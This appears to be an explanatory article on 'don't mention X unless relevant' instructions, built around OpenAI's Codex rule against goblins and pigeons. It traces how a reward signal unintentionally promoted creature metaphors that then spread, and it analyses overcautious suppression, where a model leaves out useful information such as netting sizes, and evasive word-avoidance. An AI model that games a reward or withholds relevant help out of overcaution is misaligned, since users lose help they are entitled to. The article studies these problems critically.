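# Instructions that tell an AI model not to mention something unless it is relevant: how models interpret and overgeneralize them

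## OpenAI's rule against mentioning goblins and pigeons

A relevance-gated prohibition is an instruction telling a language model to avoid something unless it is relevant to the user's request. Developers use such instructions to rid a model of an annoying habit while leaving it free to discuss the subject when a user wants to. The best-known example is a sentence that OpenAI wrote for GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It tells the model never to "talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless the subject is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

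OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, when Codex had 4 million active users, according to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*. The company publishes the code of the Codex command-line program, including its prompts, so anyone could read the sentence. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, posted it on 28 April, and it became a meme the same day.

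### How the sentence reaches the model

A language model works by continuing a text. In a product such as Codex, the developer begins that text with a system prompt, which comes before the user's first message and describes the assistant's role and how it should behave. OpenAI also calls it the developer prompt, and in Codex's files it is named "base instructions". Users rarely look at it, but the model processes it with every request.

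The people who maintain a software project's code may also leave instructions for agents in files called AGENTS.md. According to the Codex prompt for an earlier model, which Tech Dev Notes' *gpt_5_1_prompt.md* reproduces, Codex sends the main AGENTS.md files together with the developer message, and direct instructions from the system, the developer or the user take priority over them.

A system prompt only changes what the model is likely to write; it doesn't search the finished answer for "pigeon" and remove the word, as a filter would. The model has to infer from the wording what the developer wanted. The sentence about goblins is in the prompt whether a user needs help with a payroll database or is writing a game about goblins.

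Early reports disagreed on how often the sentence occurs. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* quoted it from two places in the prompt, while a Business Insider article, reposted as Techflie's *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026), counted four. Docs.rs' *lha 1.0.2*, a software package that puts the name "LHA" where Codex's files have "Codex", includes a copy of the model file that shows both counts are right. The file contains two versions of the GPT-5.5 prompt with the sentence twice in each, so a model given either version receives the rule twice. In the base instructions, the sentence appears once among the rules for final answers and once among the rules for the short progress updates that the agent sends while it works. The other version is a template with an empty slot for a personality text. Both copies of the sentence in the template are outside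 that slot, so switching to another personality does not remove them.

### The parts of the sentence

The sentence has five working parts, and most of the disputes about how a model should read it concern one part or another.

| Part | Words in the Codex sentence | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Force | "Never talk about" | Sets how strict the ban is |
| Listed targets | "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" | Names what the model should avoid |
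| Catch-all | "or other animals or creatures" | Extends the list to a whole category |
| Gate | "unless it is … relevant to the user's query" | States when the target is allowed |
| Threshold words | "absolutely and unambiguously" | Set how clear the relevance has to be |

The rule's "never" is strong, but "talk about" is imprecise. GPT-5.5 had no particular tendency to discuss goblins as a subject. Barron Roth, a Google employee, posted what looked like a search of chat logs from agents running on the model in Openclaw, a different agent program. One agent had written "goblin" to its user several times in a single day, and Gizmodo's reporter thought it seemed to use the word as a person might use "thingy". Calling a software bug a goblin is not literally talking about goblins, so the rule covers it only if the model interprets the rule as a ban on using the word, or on using it in that way.

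The list consists of four imaginary creatures and two real animals. The catch-all extends it to a category without clear limits. That category clearly includes frogs and the user's dog. Whether it includes ghosts is less clear, and the prompt itself mentions one, in an instruction to make sure the model is answering the newest request and not "an older ghost still lingering in the thread".

The relevance exception in the goblin rule differs from other exceptions in the same prompt, according to the Docs.rs copy. The model may not use emojis or em dashes "unless explicitly instructed", and it can check the conversation for such an instruction. The prompt also bars destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user has clearly asked for them, and tells the model to ask for approval first if the request is ambiguous. The goblin rule requires the model to judge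 relevance but gives no procedure for doubtful cases. The wording of its threshold, however, favours leaving out a pigeon that is only probably relevant.

Suppose a user asks why the goblins in a game walk through walls. An answer that names the goblins contains a legitimate mention, which the request calls for and the gate should let through. If the user asks about a configuration error and the model calls the error a little goblin, that is an unwarranted mention, the kind OpenAI wanted to stop. Collateral suppression is the loss of legitimate mentions because of the rule, as when the model writes only "the enemy units" in its answer about the game. Spread is a change in words, subjects or attitudes that the rule does not name, for example if the model stopped making any playful comparisons, even those without animals.

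### Where the habit came from

OpenAI published its explanation, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), one day after Willison's post. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began to look for verbal tics, expressions that a model repeats with little regard to context. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gave no base rates for these relative increases, so both words may still have been rare. At the time, the company did not find the increases especially alarming.

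The creatures became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that they clustered in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so on average they mentioned "goblin" about 78 times as often as other answers.

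OpenAI accepted that the goblins came partly from a prompt asking for playfulness, which will produce some odd metaphors. But mentions of goblins also seemed to increase from one model release to the next, which suggested that training contributed. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to a task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. One of OpenAI's reward signals was meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. The researchers used Codex to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward gave the creature outputs the higher score, though this figure does not measure how strong the preference was. OpenAI had intended the signal to reward a style, and creature metaphors happened to score well on it.

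This did not explain the third of goblin mentions that appeared without the Nerdy prompt, since OpenAI had applied the reward only in the Nerdy condition. To see whether the habit was spreading beyond that condition, the researchers tracked the rate of creature words during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, and OpenAI concluded that the model had transferred the style from the Nerdy condition to the other.

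The company also described a feedback loop that would make the transfer worse. Answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning can be reused in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. If some of those answers mention goblins, fine-tuning directly teaches the model to mention them, without any personality prompt. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

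The evidence for the skewed reward is fairly direct, since the audit compared outputs for the same task. The loop is more of a reconstruction. The creature words were in the data and the mechanism is plausible, but OpenAI reported no experiment that trained the same model without the reward, or without the recycled answers, to see whether the goblins went away. Training had reinforced a manner of writing, and the rule OpenAI then wrote for Codex names its most visible symptom, the word "goblin", instead of the style itself.

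### Why GPT-5.5 got an instruction

By the time OpenAI published its account, it had addressed the cause for later models by retiring the Nerdy personality in March, removing the reward that favoured creatures, and filtering creature words out of training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone knew where the goblins came from. GPT-5.5 never offered a Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, and the company added the instruction to the developer prompt "to mitigate" it. Retraining a finished model is slow and expensive, whereas a prompt instruction takes effect at the next session and is easy to remove.

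The six creatures named in the Codex sentence almost certainly came from the search of the fine-tuning data, though OpenAI did not say so. Besides goblins and gremlins, the search had turned up "a whole family of other odd creatures". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The Codex sentence names all six tic words and omits frogs, evidently because the model mostly used that word properly. But the sentence also covers "other animals or creatures", so a frog has to pass the same strict test as a goblin.

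Codex was a likely place for the habit to show because, as OpenAI put it, "Codex is, after all, quite nerdy". The rest of the prompt supports this. In the Docs.rs copy, the personality section describes an agent that is "intelligent, playful, curious, and deeply present", with a taste for "wry humor", and the line directly before the goblin sentence requires the tone of final answers to match that personality. OpenAI was therefore asking for much the same playful manner that the Nerdy reward had encouraged, while forbidding one of the habits it produced. The Codex prompt for GPT-5.1 is much drier. It sets a default tone that is "concise, direct, and friendly", and its long instructions on style and final answers, as Tech Dev Notes gives them, contain no rule about creatures.

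Sentences near the goblin rule address other tics. One tells the model not to lean on the words "seam", "cut" and "safe-cut" as "generic explanatory filler". This rule covers only the bad use, so a model helping with a sewing pattern has no reason to avoid "seam". OpenAI could have written the goblin rule the same way, as a ban on creatures in metaphors. Instead, it banned the subject and added an exception, so every proper use of the word has to qualify for that exception.

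Before OpenAI published its account, Gizmodo considered whether the animals might be canary words, planted in the prompt to help detect attacks, but thought them too similar to each other for that. Others suspected a publicity stunt. Nick Pash, who works on Codex, denied that the rule was a marketing gimmick and told Roth that the behaviour in the chat logs was "indeed one of the reasons" for it. There may have been other reasons, but the account OpenAI published the next day does not mention any.

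### The command that removes the rule

OpenAI ended its account with a short command for users who want to "let the creatures run free". The command reads Codex's local copy of the base instructions for GPT-5.5, deletes every line that contains the word "goblins", saves the rest to a temporary file and starts Codex with that file as its instructions. The rule appears twice, each time on its own line, so the command removes both copies and leaves the other text unchanged.

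OpenAI offered this as a joke with a practical use, but it is also a good way to test what the rule does, because it yields two prompts that differ in one repeated sentence and can be run on the same model. Comparing a model that has the whole Codex prompt with one that has no prompt gives results that are much harder to interpret, because the personality text and dozens of other style rules change at the same time. The base instructions include the playful personality, while the template version can carry a different one, so a careful tester would start both runs from a saved file and not compare the edited file with whatever Codex loads by default. OpenAI published no such comparison, and its account gives figures for how the goblins arose but not for how much the instruction reduced them.

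### The later history of the rule

Codex soon offered newer models than GPT-5.5. By 3 September 2026, its model picker included GPT-6 Astra and three versions of GPT-5.6, according to *GPT-6 Astra Arrives* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide to Codex. *Outcome-First Prompting* (Vaughan, 2026) reported that Codex shipped updated, leaner instructions for the GPT-5.6 models from version 0.144.6.

The documentation of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek includes a template from about this period. The template requires Codex 0.144.0 or later, the same minimum that *The GPT-5.6 Migration Playbook* (Vaughan, 2026) gives for GPT-5.6. Its opening lines keep the older wording about a workspace that the agent and user share, but its personality section is new. That section no longer opens with the "vivid inner life" and now describes the agent as an "excellent communicator with a curious, rich personality".

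It is unclear whether the goblin sentence survived this rewriting. OpenAI may have cut it, because it had removed the reward and cleaned the data, so later models should need the rule less, and a company trimming its prompts would look first at lines that no longer have any effect. Anthropic dropped a similar rule. It used the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 to tell the model to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", but left the line out of the prompt for Opus 4.7, presumably because the new model no longer had the habit, as Willison (2026) suggested in *system-prompts*. However, the shared opening lines show that OpenAI carries text over from one prompt to the next, and it has no reason to delete a rule that appears to do no harm. Codex users can check their own version with a command-line option Vaughan describes, `--print-instructions`, which displays what the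 program sends to the model.

### The argument that such a rule is harmless

Whether a leftover instruction like this matters depends on its side effects, which OpenAI did not discuss. It is intuitive to think there are none, which is probably why developers write such rules so freely. The argument for that view has the following steps.

1. The model can tell when the target is relevant to the user's query.
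2. The rule reaches only what its authors meant it to reach.
3. Once the gate is open, the model answers as it would have answered without the rule.
4. Therefore the rule costs the user nothing that the user would have wanted.

The argument is only about whether the rule does harm. A model might ignore the rule and keep calling bugs goblins, which would make the rule useless but not necessarily harmful. The three premises are claims about how models behave, and any one of them could be false even if the other two are true.

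Relevance is easy to establish for the game about goblins but harder in other cases. Gremlin, for example, is also the name of a language for querying graph databases. A user may ask why a page loads slowly without mentioning Gremlin, even though the slow part of the project is written in it. A competent engineer would name the language at once. But the Codex sentence requires absolute and unambiguous relevance to "the user's query", and here the relevance comes from a file that the model opened later. A cautious model could therefore write "the query language" instead of "Gremlin".

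As for the second premise, the catch-all already puts frogs back under the rule. The model might also apply the rule where OpenAI gave no sign of wanting it. Both copies of the sentence appear under headings about messages to the user, but the same model writes code, comments and invented sample data for tests, and it may keep animals out of those too. Or it may take the rule as a hint about tone and become more solemn in general.

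The third premise is the least obvious. If a user asks for a guide to a city's birds, the model might correctly decide that it can mention pigeons but still give them one line instead of the paragraph it would otherwise have written, or add a remark to justify including them. A test that only checked for the word "pigeon" would count either response as a success.

Developers are also unlikely to hear about failures of this sort. OpenAI learned about the unwanted goblins because users complained and employees kept seeing them. A reader is much less likely to notice that the model left out a mention of pigeons, because they would have to know what it would have written without the rule.

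## What "relevant" can mean

A model could reasonably interpret "relevant" in at least five ways, and its choice can determine whether a goblin or a pigeon counts as relevant even to an ordinary request. The argument that a rule like the Codex one is harmless assumes that the word has one meaning, because it relies on the model being able to tell when these creatures are relevant to the user's query.

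### Five senses of relevance

- Topic: the user asks about the target, as in "How long do pigeons live?"
- Need: the user does not name the target, but a good answer has to.
- Material: the target occurs in something the user supplied, such as a file in the project.
- Illustration: the target would help the reader as an example or a metaphor.
- Style: the user asked for a kind of writing where the target is at home, such as a fairy tale.

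It is easy to confuse a word's presence in the user's files with a need to mention it. If a game project has a class named `Goblin` and the user wants the save menu fixed, the answer doesn't need the word. The phrase "the user's query" is also unclear, because the query could include more or less of the text in front of the model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide for developers, explains that the model receives each AGENTS.md file as a separate user-role message before the request the user typed. Code that the agent opens later arrives as tool output. A note about goblins in AGENTS.md therefore has the same status as something the user said, while a `Goblin` class does not, although the same person may have written both.

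The illustration sense of "relevant" causes the most trouble for OpenAI's rule. OpenAI wanted to stop a habit of using creature metaphors, so a model that counts an apt metaphor as relevant would still make the mentions the rule is meant to prevent. The rule doesn't mention metaphors, so a model with only the prompt must guess that OpenAI did not mean this sense.

Style has to mean a style the user asked for. The Codex prompt already includes an instruction to be playful, so if the developer's preferred style counted, the relevance condition would be met in every session.

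### Relevance in the philosophy of language

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people expect each contribution to a conversation to suit its purpose at that point. One of the maxims he derived from this, the maxim of relation, is "Be relevant". Grice admitted that this short formula hid unsolved problems, among them "what different kinds and focuses of relevance there may be". In one of his examples, someone mixing a cake does not expect a helper to hand over a good book, or even an oven cloth, because the cloth won't be useful until later.

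Relevance can also change while a coding agent works. The `Goblin` class may be irrelevant while the agent looks for the code that handles damage, then become relevant when the agent finds the bug in that class. The Codex rule covers progress updates as well as final answers, so whether the agent should mention the class can change from one message to the next, even though the user's query stays the same.

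Grice's account also applies to the rule itself. A cooperative assistant already avoids irrelevant remarks on every subject, so an instruction not to mention goblins unless they are relevant is, read literally, redundant. But Grice held that listeners assume a speaker has a reason for saying something, and look for it. Here the obvious reading is that the developer wants goblins held to a higher standard of relevance than other subjects. A model may therefore apply even a plain "unless relevant" strictly, without a word such as "clearly".

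In *Relevance* (1986), the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson replaced Grice's maxims with a trade-off between effect and effort. On their account, information is relevant to a person if it improves their beliefs by supporting a new conclusion, strengthening an existing belief or overturning one. Other things being equal, its relevance increases with the size of these effects and decreases with the effort needed to process it.

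Wilson and Sperber use an example in *Relevance Theory* (2004) to illustrate that relevance comes in degrees. Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, phones the host of a dinner party to ask what is on the menu. The host could reply that they are serving meat, that they are serving chicken, or that either they are serving chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46. All three replies are relevant, but "chicken" is the most relevant. More follows from it than from "meat", including that Mary can't eat the meal. The third reply conveys the same fact as "chicken", because 7² − 3 is 46, but Mary has to do arithmetic to get it.

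An agent that writes "the class for the small green enemies" to avoid writing `Goblin` is giving the third kind of reply, because the reader gets the same information with more work. The account also helps explain why a harmless joke turns into a verbal tic. OpenAI wrote that a single "little goblin" in an answer "could be harmless, even charming". By the twentieth time, the word no longer has any effect, and the reader still has to translate it back into "bug". The relevance of a metaphor therefore depends partly on how often the reader has already seen it, and a model starting a new session usually can't know that.

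Sperber and Wilson treat relevance as a matter of degree that is always relative to a person. They don't define a threshold for when something is relevant enough to mention, let alone "absolutely" relevant. A developer who writes an "unless" clause has to set that threshold or leave it to the model.

### Six hard cases

In the table below, "yes" means that the sense, taken alone, would open the gate for the word in brackets.

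| Request | Topic | Need | Material | Illustration | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How long do pigeons live?" (pigeon) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "How do I keep birds off my balcony?" (pigeon) | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "Why do enemies take damage twice?", where the bug is in the `Goblin` class (goblin) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Tell my daughter a bedtime story" (goblin) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
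| "Why does this test fail only sometimes?" (gremlin) | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| "What's your favourite word that starts with g and ends with n?" (goblin) | No | No | No | Arguably | No |

The question about pigeons is easy. In the balcony case the user said "birds", which on a generous reading might make pigeons part of the topic. The better reason to name them is that the advice depends on the bird. Netting with a 50 mm mesh keeps out pigeons, but keeping out sparrows takes a mesh of about 19 mm. An answer that recommends "netting of a suitable size" follows a strict reading of the rule but doesn't tell the user which size they need.

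In the game example, the user said only "enemies", so the word "goblin" isn't relevant in the topic sense, but any sensible report of the fix has to use it. The Codex prompt in OpenAI's guide includes rules for writing file paths so that the user can click on them. If the agent changed `Goblin.ts` and follows those rules, the word will appear in its answer even if the agent doesn't use it in a sentence. If the user had asked about the game's save menu instead, the word would still be relevant in the material sense but not in the need sense, so the material sense alone is a poor test.

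The need sense works poorly for the bedtime story. A story needs a character, but no particular one. A goblin isn't needed because a bear would do just as well, and a bear isn't needed because a rabbit would. Since the Codex rule also covers animals in general, a model that reasoned this way would exclude every creature. Hardly any parent would call a rabbit irrelevant to a bedtime story, so the model needs the style sense to get this case right.

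"Gremlin" for an intermittent fault is barely a metaphor, since dictionaries list the meaning and British airmen were blaming gremlins for unexplained aircraft faults by the Second World War. It's also the sort of use OpenAI wanted to stop, so the illustration sense of "relevant" would wrongly allow it. The case is less clear if the user wrote "there's a gremlin in my build", because a reply that repeats the word once is only using the user's own wording.

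For the last request, "goblin" is a correct answer, but so are "garden", "green" and "gremlin", so the model can answer without it. Whether "goblin" is relevant depends largely on why the user is asking. Someone who has seen the jokes about Codex may be asking to find out whether the model will say the word. The word is then the point of the exchange, and by Grice's standard it is relevant even though the message names no creature. The same message from someone who likes word puzzles has no such purpose. Avoiding the word may also be dishonest, because if the model would have said "goblin" without the rule, "garden" is not a true report of its favourite, so far as a model has one.

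### What the threshold words change

"Clearly" and "unambiguously" describe how certain the relevance is. "Unambiguously" is stricter because, taken literally, it excludes any request that has a second reading on which the target doesn't matter. "Absolutely" could refer to the degree of relevance or just be emphasis. The next table applies three wordings to the same six cases. The verdicts are based on the wording alone, and a real model may behave differently.

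| Case | "unless relevant" | "unless clearly relevant" | "unless absolutely and unambiguously relevant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about pigeons | Mention | Mention | Mention |
| Birds on a balcony | Mention | Probably mention | Leave out |
| Bug in the `Goblin` class | Mention | Mention | Probably mention |
| Bedtime story | Allowed | Doubtful | Leave out |
| "Gremlin" for a fault | Allowed, if metaphors count | Leave out | Leave out |
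| Favourite word | Allowed | Doubtful | Leave out |

The gremlin is the only mention OpenAI would want to prevent, and "clearly" is enough to prevent it. The strictest wording also rules out the pigeons on the balcony and the goblin in the story. OpenAI may have chosen that wording for emphasis, to overcome a strong habit, rather than to set a standard of proof. But the model cannot distinguish between these purposes, and if it reads the wording literally, it will apply a standard of proof.

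How strict the standard for relevance should be depends on how much harm an irrelevant mention does compared with the good a relevant one does. Let p be the probability that a mention is relevant to this user, B the benefit if it is, and H the harm if it isn't. Including the mention is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently when p > H/(B + H). Suppose "clearly" relevant means at least 75% sure, and "absolutely and unambiguously" relevant means at least 95%. The first standard makes sense if an irrelevant mention does three times as much harm as a relevant one does good, and the second if it does nineteen times as much.

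Now suppose that pigeons are the culprits on four balconies in five, so p is 80%. The mention passes a 75% threshold and fails a 95% one. Leaving it out would be right only if an unnecessary sentence about pigeons were more than four times as bad as buying the wrong net, which is absurd. But the word "gremlin" adds almost nothing to "intermittent fault", so B is close to zero, and even mild annoyance pushes the sensible threshold towards 100%. A very strict threshold therefore suits decorative uses of a word but is badly wrong for informative ones, and the Codex sentence applies the same threshold to both.

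So the strictest wording, at least on its most natural reading, excludes useful mentions that are only probably relevant. But the model can still say that 50 mm netting works for pigeons and that sparrows need a finer mesh. This helps everyone who asks, whichever bird they have, so it is certainly relevant even when the model can't be sure there are pigeons. The rule doesn't specify whether the mention must be unambiguously relevant or the pigeons must be unambiguously present.

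Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026 in the company's archive of system prompts, also uses the word "absolutely" but handles this kind of doubt differently. If Claude isn't "absolutely certain" that a fact it recalls is true and pertinent to the query, it should say so. Claude can therefore include a doubtful fact with a warning, whereas under the Codex sentence, the model can only leave it out.

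### "Unless relevant" in Anthropic's prompts

Willison (2026) pointed out that Anthropic publishes dated system prompts for the Claude apps but not for Claude Code, its counterpart to Codex. The published prompts show that developers were writing rules against mentioning something unless it is relevant well over a year before the goblin rule.

On 12 July 2024, the prompts for Claude Opus 3 and Claude Haiku 3 told the model not to mention the information about itself unless this was "directly pertinent to the human's query". The prompts for Claude Sonnet 3.5 dated 12 July and 9 September set the same threshold. By 22 October 2024, the prompt for Claude Haiku 3.5 required only that the information be "pertinent". Anthropic gave no reason for the change. The weaker wording makes a difference in cases like the balcony. If a user asks why Claude got last week's football result wrong, the date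 of its training data is pertinent because it explains the error, but it is debatable whether that date is "directly" pertinent to a question about football.

The Haiku 3.5 prompt had one rule against mentioning the cutoff date, after which the model has no reliable knowledge, and another against mentioning possible mistakes, each "unless relevant". Claude also had to avoid mentioning both in the same response and keep caveats to one sentence. A length limit is easier to follow than a relevance standard, and it reduces the damage when the model treats too much as relevant.

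The rule about the cutoff date has lasted through the prompts for Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025 and 18 January 2026), Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026), Sonnet 4.6 (17 February) and Opus 4.7 (16 April), which all say that Claude does not remind the person of the date "unless it is relevant to the person's message". Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, and the 30 October and 9 November versions in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) reword the prohibition as a permission, saying that Claude "only mentions the cutoff when relevant". All these prompts also name situations in which Claude should bring the subject up, such as questions about who currently holds an office. These situations give Claude worked examples of relevance in the need sense, since a user who asks about a prime minister has not asked about training data.

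A rule about the 2024 US presidential election did not last as long. The Opus 4.6 prompt of 5 February 2026 states that Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris and is the current president, and tells Claude not to mention this "unless it is relevant to the user's query". The Sonnet 4.6 prompt, twelve days later, and the Opus 4.7 prompt omit the passage. The rule set two slightly different conditions. Claude could give the information "if asked about the election", which is the topic sense of relevance, while the final sentence required only relevance. A user who asks who has to sign a bill before it becomes law has not asked about the election, but may well need the president's name.

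In the rules about the election and about Claude itself, the prompt gives the model information and then tells it not to mention that information unless it is relevant. Anthropic presumably feared that the model would use a fact too readily because it was in the prompt. OpenAI's rule about goblins has to counteract a habit that its model learned in training.

### Gates that open on request

Developers can avoid most of these difficulties by making the exception depend on something the user has said or done. For example, under the cursing rule in Anthropic's version of 9 November 2026, Claude may swear only if the user requests it or swears a lot. The Opus 4.7 prompt has a similar rule for emojis, which allows them if the user asks for them or used one in the message just before. Claude can check the conversation for either condition without estimating what the user would find useful. Under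 both rules, Claude should still use restraint once a condition is met. The Codex sentence has no such clause, so once a pigeon is relevant, the model should in principle write about it as freely as about anything else.

Sometimes a developer chooses a request gate because a relevance condition would allow too many mentions. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude not to name a diagnosis that the person has not disclosed, "unless the person raises the label themselves". If a user describes months of low mood and poor sleep, the word "depression" is relevant in the need sense and perhaps the most useful word in the answer. Anthropic still wants Claude to leave it out, on the grounds that using it would amount to a diagnosis "even when phrased conversationally". Claude may instead describe what the person is going through and suggest a doctor or therapist.

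The Opus 5 prompts of 30 October and 9 November apply a request gate to politics. When a question about a politician does not ask for an evaluation, Claude leaves out the arguments of critics and supporters "unless asked". Anthropic specifies that asking who a candidate is or where they stand gets a description, whereas asking for a critique, a defence or a judgment of whether the candidate is right allows those arguments. The model still has to interpret the form of the question, but it does not have to judge the value of a possible answer.

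Codex has request gates too, including the ban on emojis and the one on destructive git commands. The instructions for GPT-5.3-Codex bar commands such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted work, "unless specifically requested or approved by the user". But a request can also be ambiguous. OpenAI's safety documentation for that model warned that simple instructions like "reset the branch" can mask dangerous operations. The user's words nearly match the command, but the user may not realise that it deletes anything. The phrase "or approved" addresses this by letting an agent in doubt ask first. Asking is sensible before destroying someone's work but would be ridiculous before mentioning a pigeon, so a rule about words has to work without this safeguard.

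The same prompt combines the two approaches in a rule that the agent may introduce non-ASCII characters only if there is "a clear justification" and the file already uses them. The first condition requires judgment, much as relevance does. The second applies the material sense of relevance, and the agent can check it by opening the file.

A request gate on the goblin rule, such as "unless the user mentions them", would block the gremlin in the test report and allow the answer about how long pigeons live. It would also block the pigeons on the balcony, and the `Goblin` class whenever the user wrote only "enemies". A request gate on cursing rarely causes this problem, because hardly any answer needs a swear word the user didn't ask for. But answers about gardens, games, diseases and databases often need an animal or creature the user didn't name.

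## How well models judge relevance

The argument that "don't mention X unless it is relevant" is a harmless instruction assumes that the model can tell when X is relevant. Ordinary software would check this in a separate step that returns true or false. A model works out whether the "unless" clause applies in the same computation that reads the request and writes the answer, and developers can't look up the result. The judgement can therefore vary with the phrasing of the request, the length of the prompt and how much the model reasons before it answers.

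The judgement may still happen at a particular place inside the model. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave three small open models simple rules, such as one to output "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and they copied the model's internal state at one layer from one run into another. In some runs they reversed the rule, so that a true condition led to "cat", to see whether a layer held the truth of the condition or the answer word. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the copied state carried the truth of the condition at layer 22 and the answer word from layer 23 on. They found a layer that held only the condition in 17 of 18 combinations of model and language.

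So a model can test a condition before choosing its words, at least for a toy rule. But it builds the test anew from the wording of each prompt, and whether something is relevant often has no definite answer, unlike whether a number is greater than 5. The toy task also requires only one decision about one word, while an agent writing a long report could mention a restricted topic, such as pigeons, in any sentence.

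### Conditional instructions

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on conditions in realistic prompts. It uses 707 instructions from 50 agent applications, averaging 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. Some constraints always applied, and others applied only under a condition, such as including a certain keyword if the output exceeds 100 words. All 15 models followed the conditional constraints less often than the unconditional ones, by between 13 and 24 percentage points. OpenAI's o1-mini, which had the best overall score, followed 59.8% of the unconditional constraints and 37.5% of the conditional ones.

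To find out why, the researchers took four of the models, removed the condition from each conditional constraint that a model had failed, and ran the model again. If it now succeeded, it could carry out the instruction and had presumably misjudged the condition. This happened in somewhat more than 30% of the failures. In most of the others, the model failed even without the condition. The conditional rules in these prompts may simply have involved harder tasks, in which case the gap of 13 to 24 points overstates how much trouble the conditions themselves cause.

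Qi and colleagues did not score a constraint when its condition was unmet, so their figures leave out cases where a model applies a rule it should have left alone. A model that overlooks the condition in an "if" rule omits something the developer wanted. Under the goblin rule, the equivalent error is collateral suppression, where a model overlooks the relevance of pigeons and leaves them out. The benchmark does not measure any equivalent of an unwarranted mention.

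Conditional rules are awkward to score. *The Stability Trap* (2026), a study of automated judges, left them out because a judge that sees only an output with something missing can't tell whether the condition was false or the model ignored the rule. An answer that doesn't mention pigeons is ambiguous in the same way.

Qi and colleagues tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Several benchmarks from 2026 cover newer models and suggest that long prompts have become much less of a problem for the best ones, though they don't compare plain and conditional constraints in the same way. In the 2025 tests, hardly any model followed every constraint in an instruction longer than 6,000 words. *LIFT* (2026) measured how well models follow a constraint on one section of a document as the other sections gain more constraints. With each step up in constraint density, GPT-5.5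 lost 1.5% and Kimi K3 almost nothing, while the small GPT-5 nano lost 5.5%.

Reasoning probably helps as well. *IFHierBench* (2026) tested seven models on nested constraints. At three levels of nesting, only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 kept more than negligible accuracy, and both ran at high reasoning effort. The paper attributes their results to explicit reasoning about the constraints. But they may simply have been the strongest models tested, so this is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning effort itself.

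The type of instruction makes a larger difference. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations with many constraints, models met 90.6% of the requirements that call for understanding, such as keeping a persona or staying within a scope, but only 37.5% of the constraints that a program can check, such as rules about format. A relevance rule is more like a limit on scope than a word count, so the 37.5% figure is weak evidence of how well models follow one.

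Models also do well with exceptions to rules they know from elsewhere. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested 12 models on professional duties of honesty, autonomy and confidentiality. Medical guidance, for example, lets a doctor withhold information if disclosing it would cause the patient serious harm. Of the 107 scenarios, 24 concerned exceptions and three lay close to the boundary of one. The actions that the models recommended scored 95.9% on average against the professional standards. But when only the stakes changed and each case stayed on the same side of the relevant rule, scores for low and high stakes differed by an average of 10.3 points, although the change should have made no difference. The models also had the advantage that professional bodies write down when their exceptions apply, whereas nobody has written down when a topic such as pigeons is relevant.

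### Irrelevant memories

Assistants with memory have to make a judgment closer to the one an "unless relevant" clause requires. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save facts and preferences from earlier conversations and can add them to the prompt in later ones. The model then has to decide which of them matter to the new request.

Models often bring up facts that don't matter. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 test cases built from the long dialogue histories of 20 users. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references when it had no memories. Its score fell to 77.6 with a simple retrieval system and to 38.0 with the worst of four memory systems. The systems were partly at fault because they returned memories even when none fitted the question. But the models also gave the memories more than twice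 as much attention as the question, after correcting for length.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, gave 18 models memories from one area of a user's life and questions from another. In one case, a user who fears deep water after nearly drowning while diving asks for documentaries about deep-sea exploration, and models warn about the phobia. The median model failed on 53% of such cases. The researchers had searched for cases that models get wrong and counted a case as failed if any of three answers was bad, so this figure does not estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

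The differences between models are more informative:

| Model | Used an irrelevant memory | Failed to use the relevant memories fully |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning version) | 91% | 12% |

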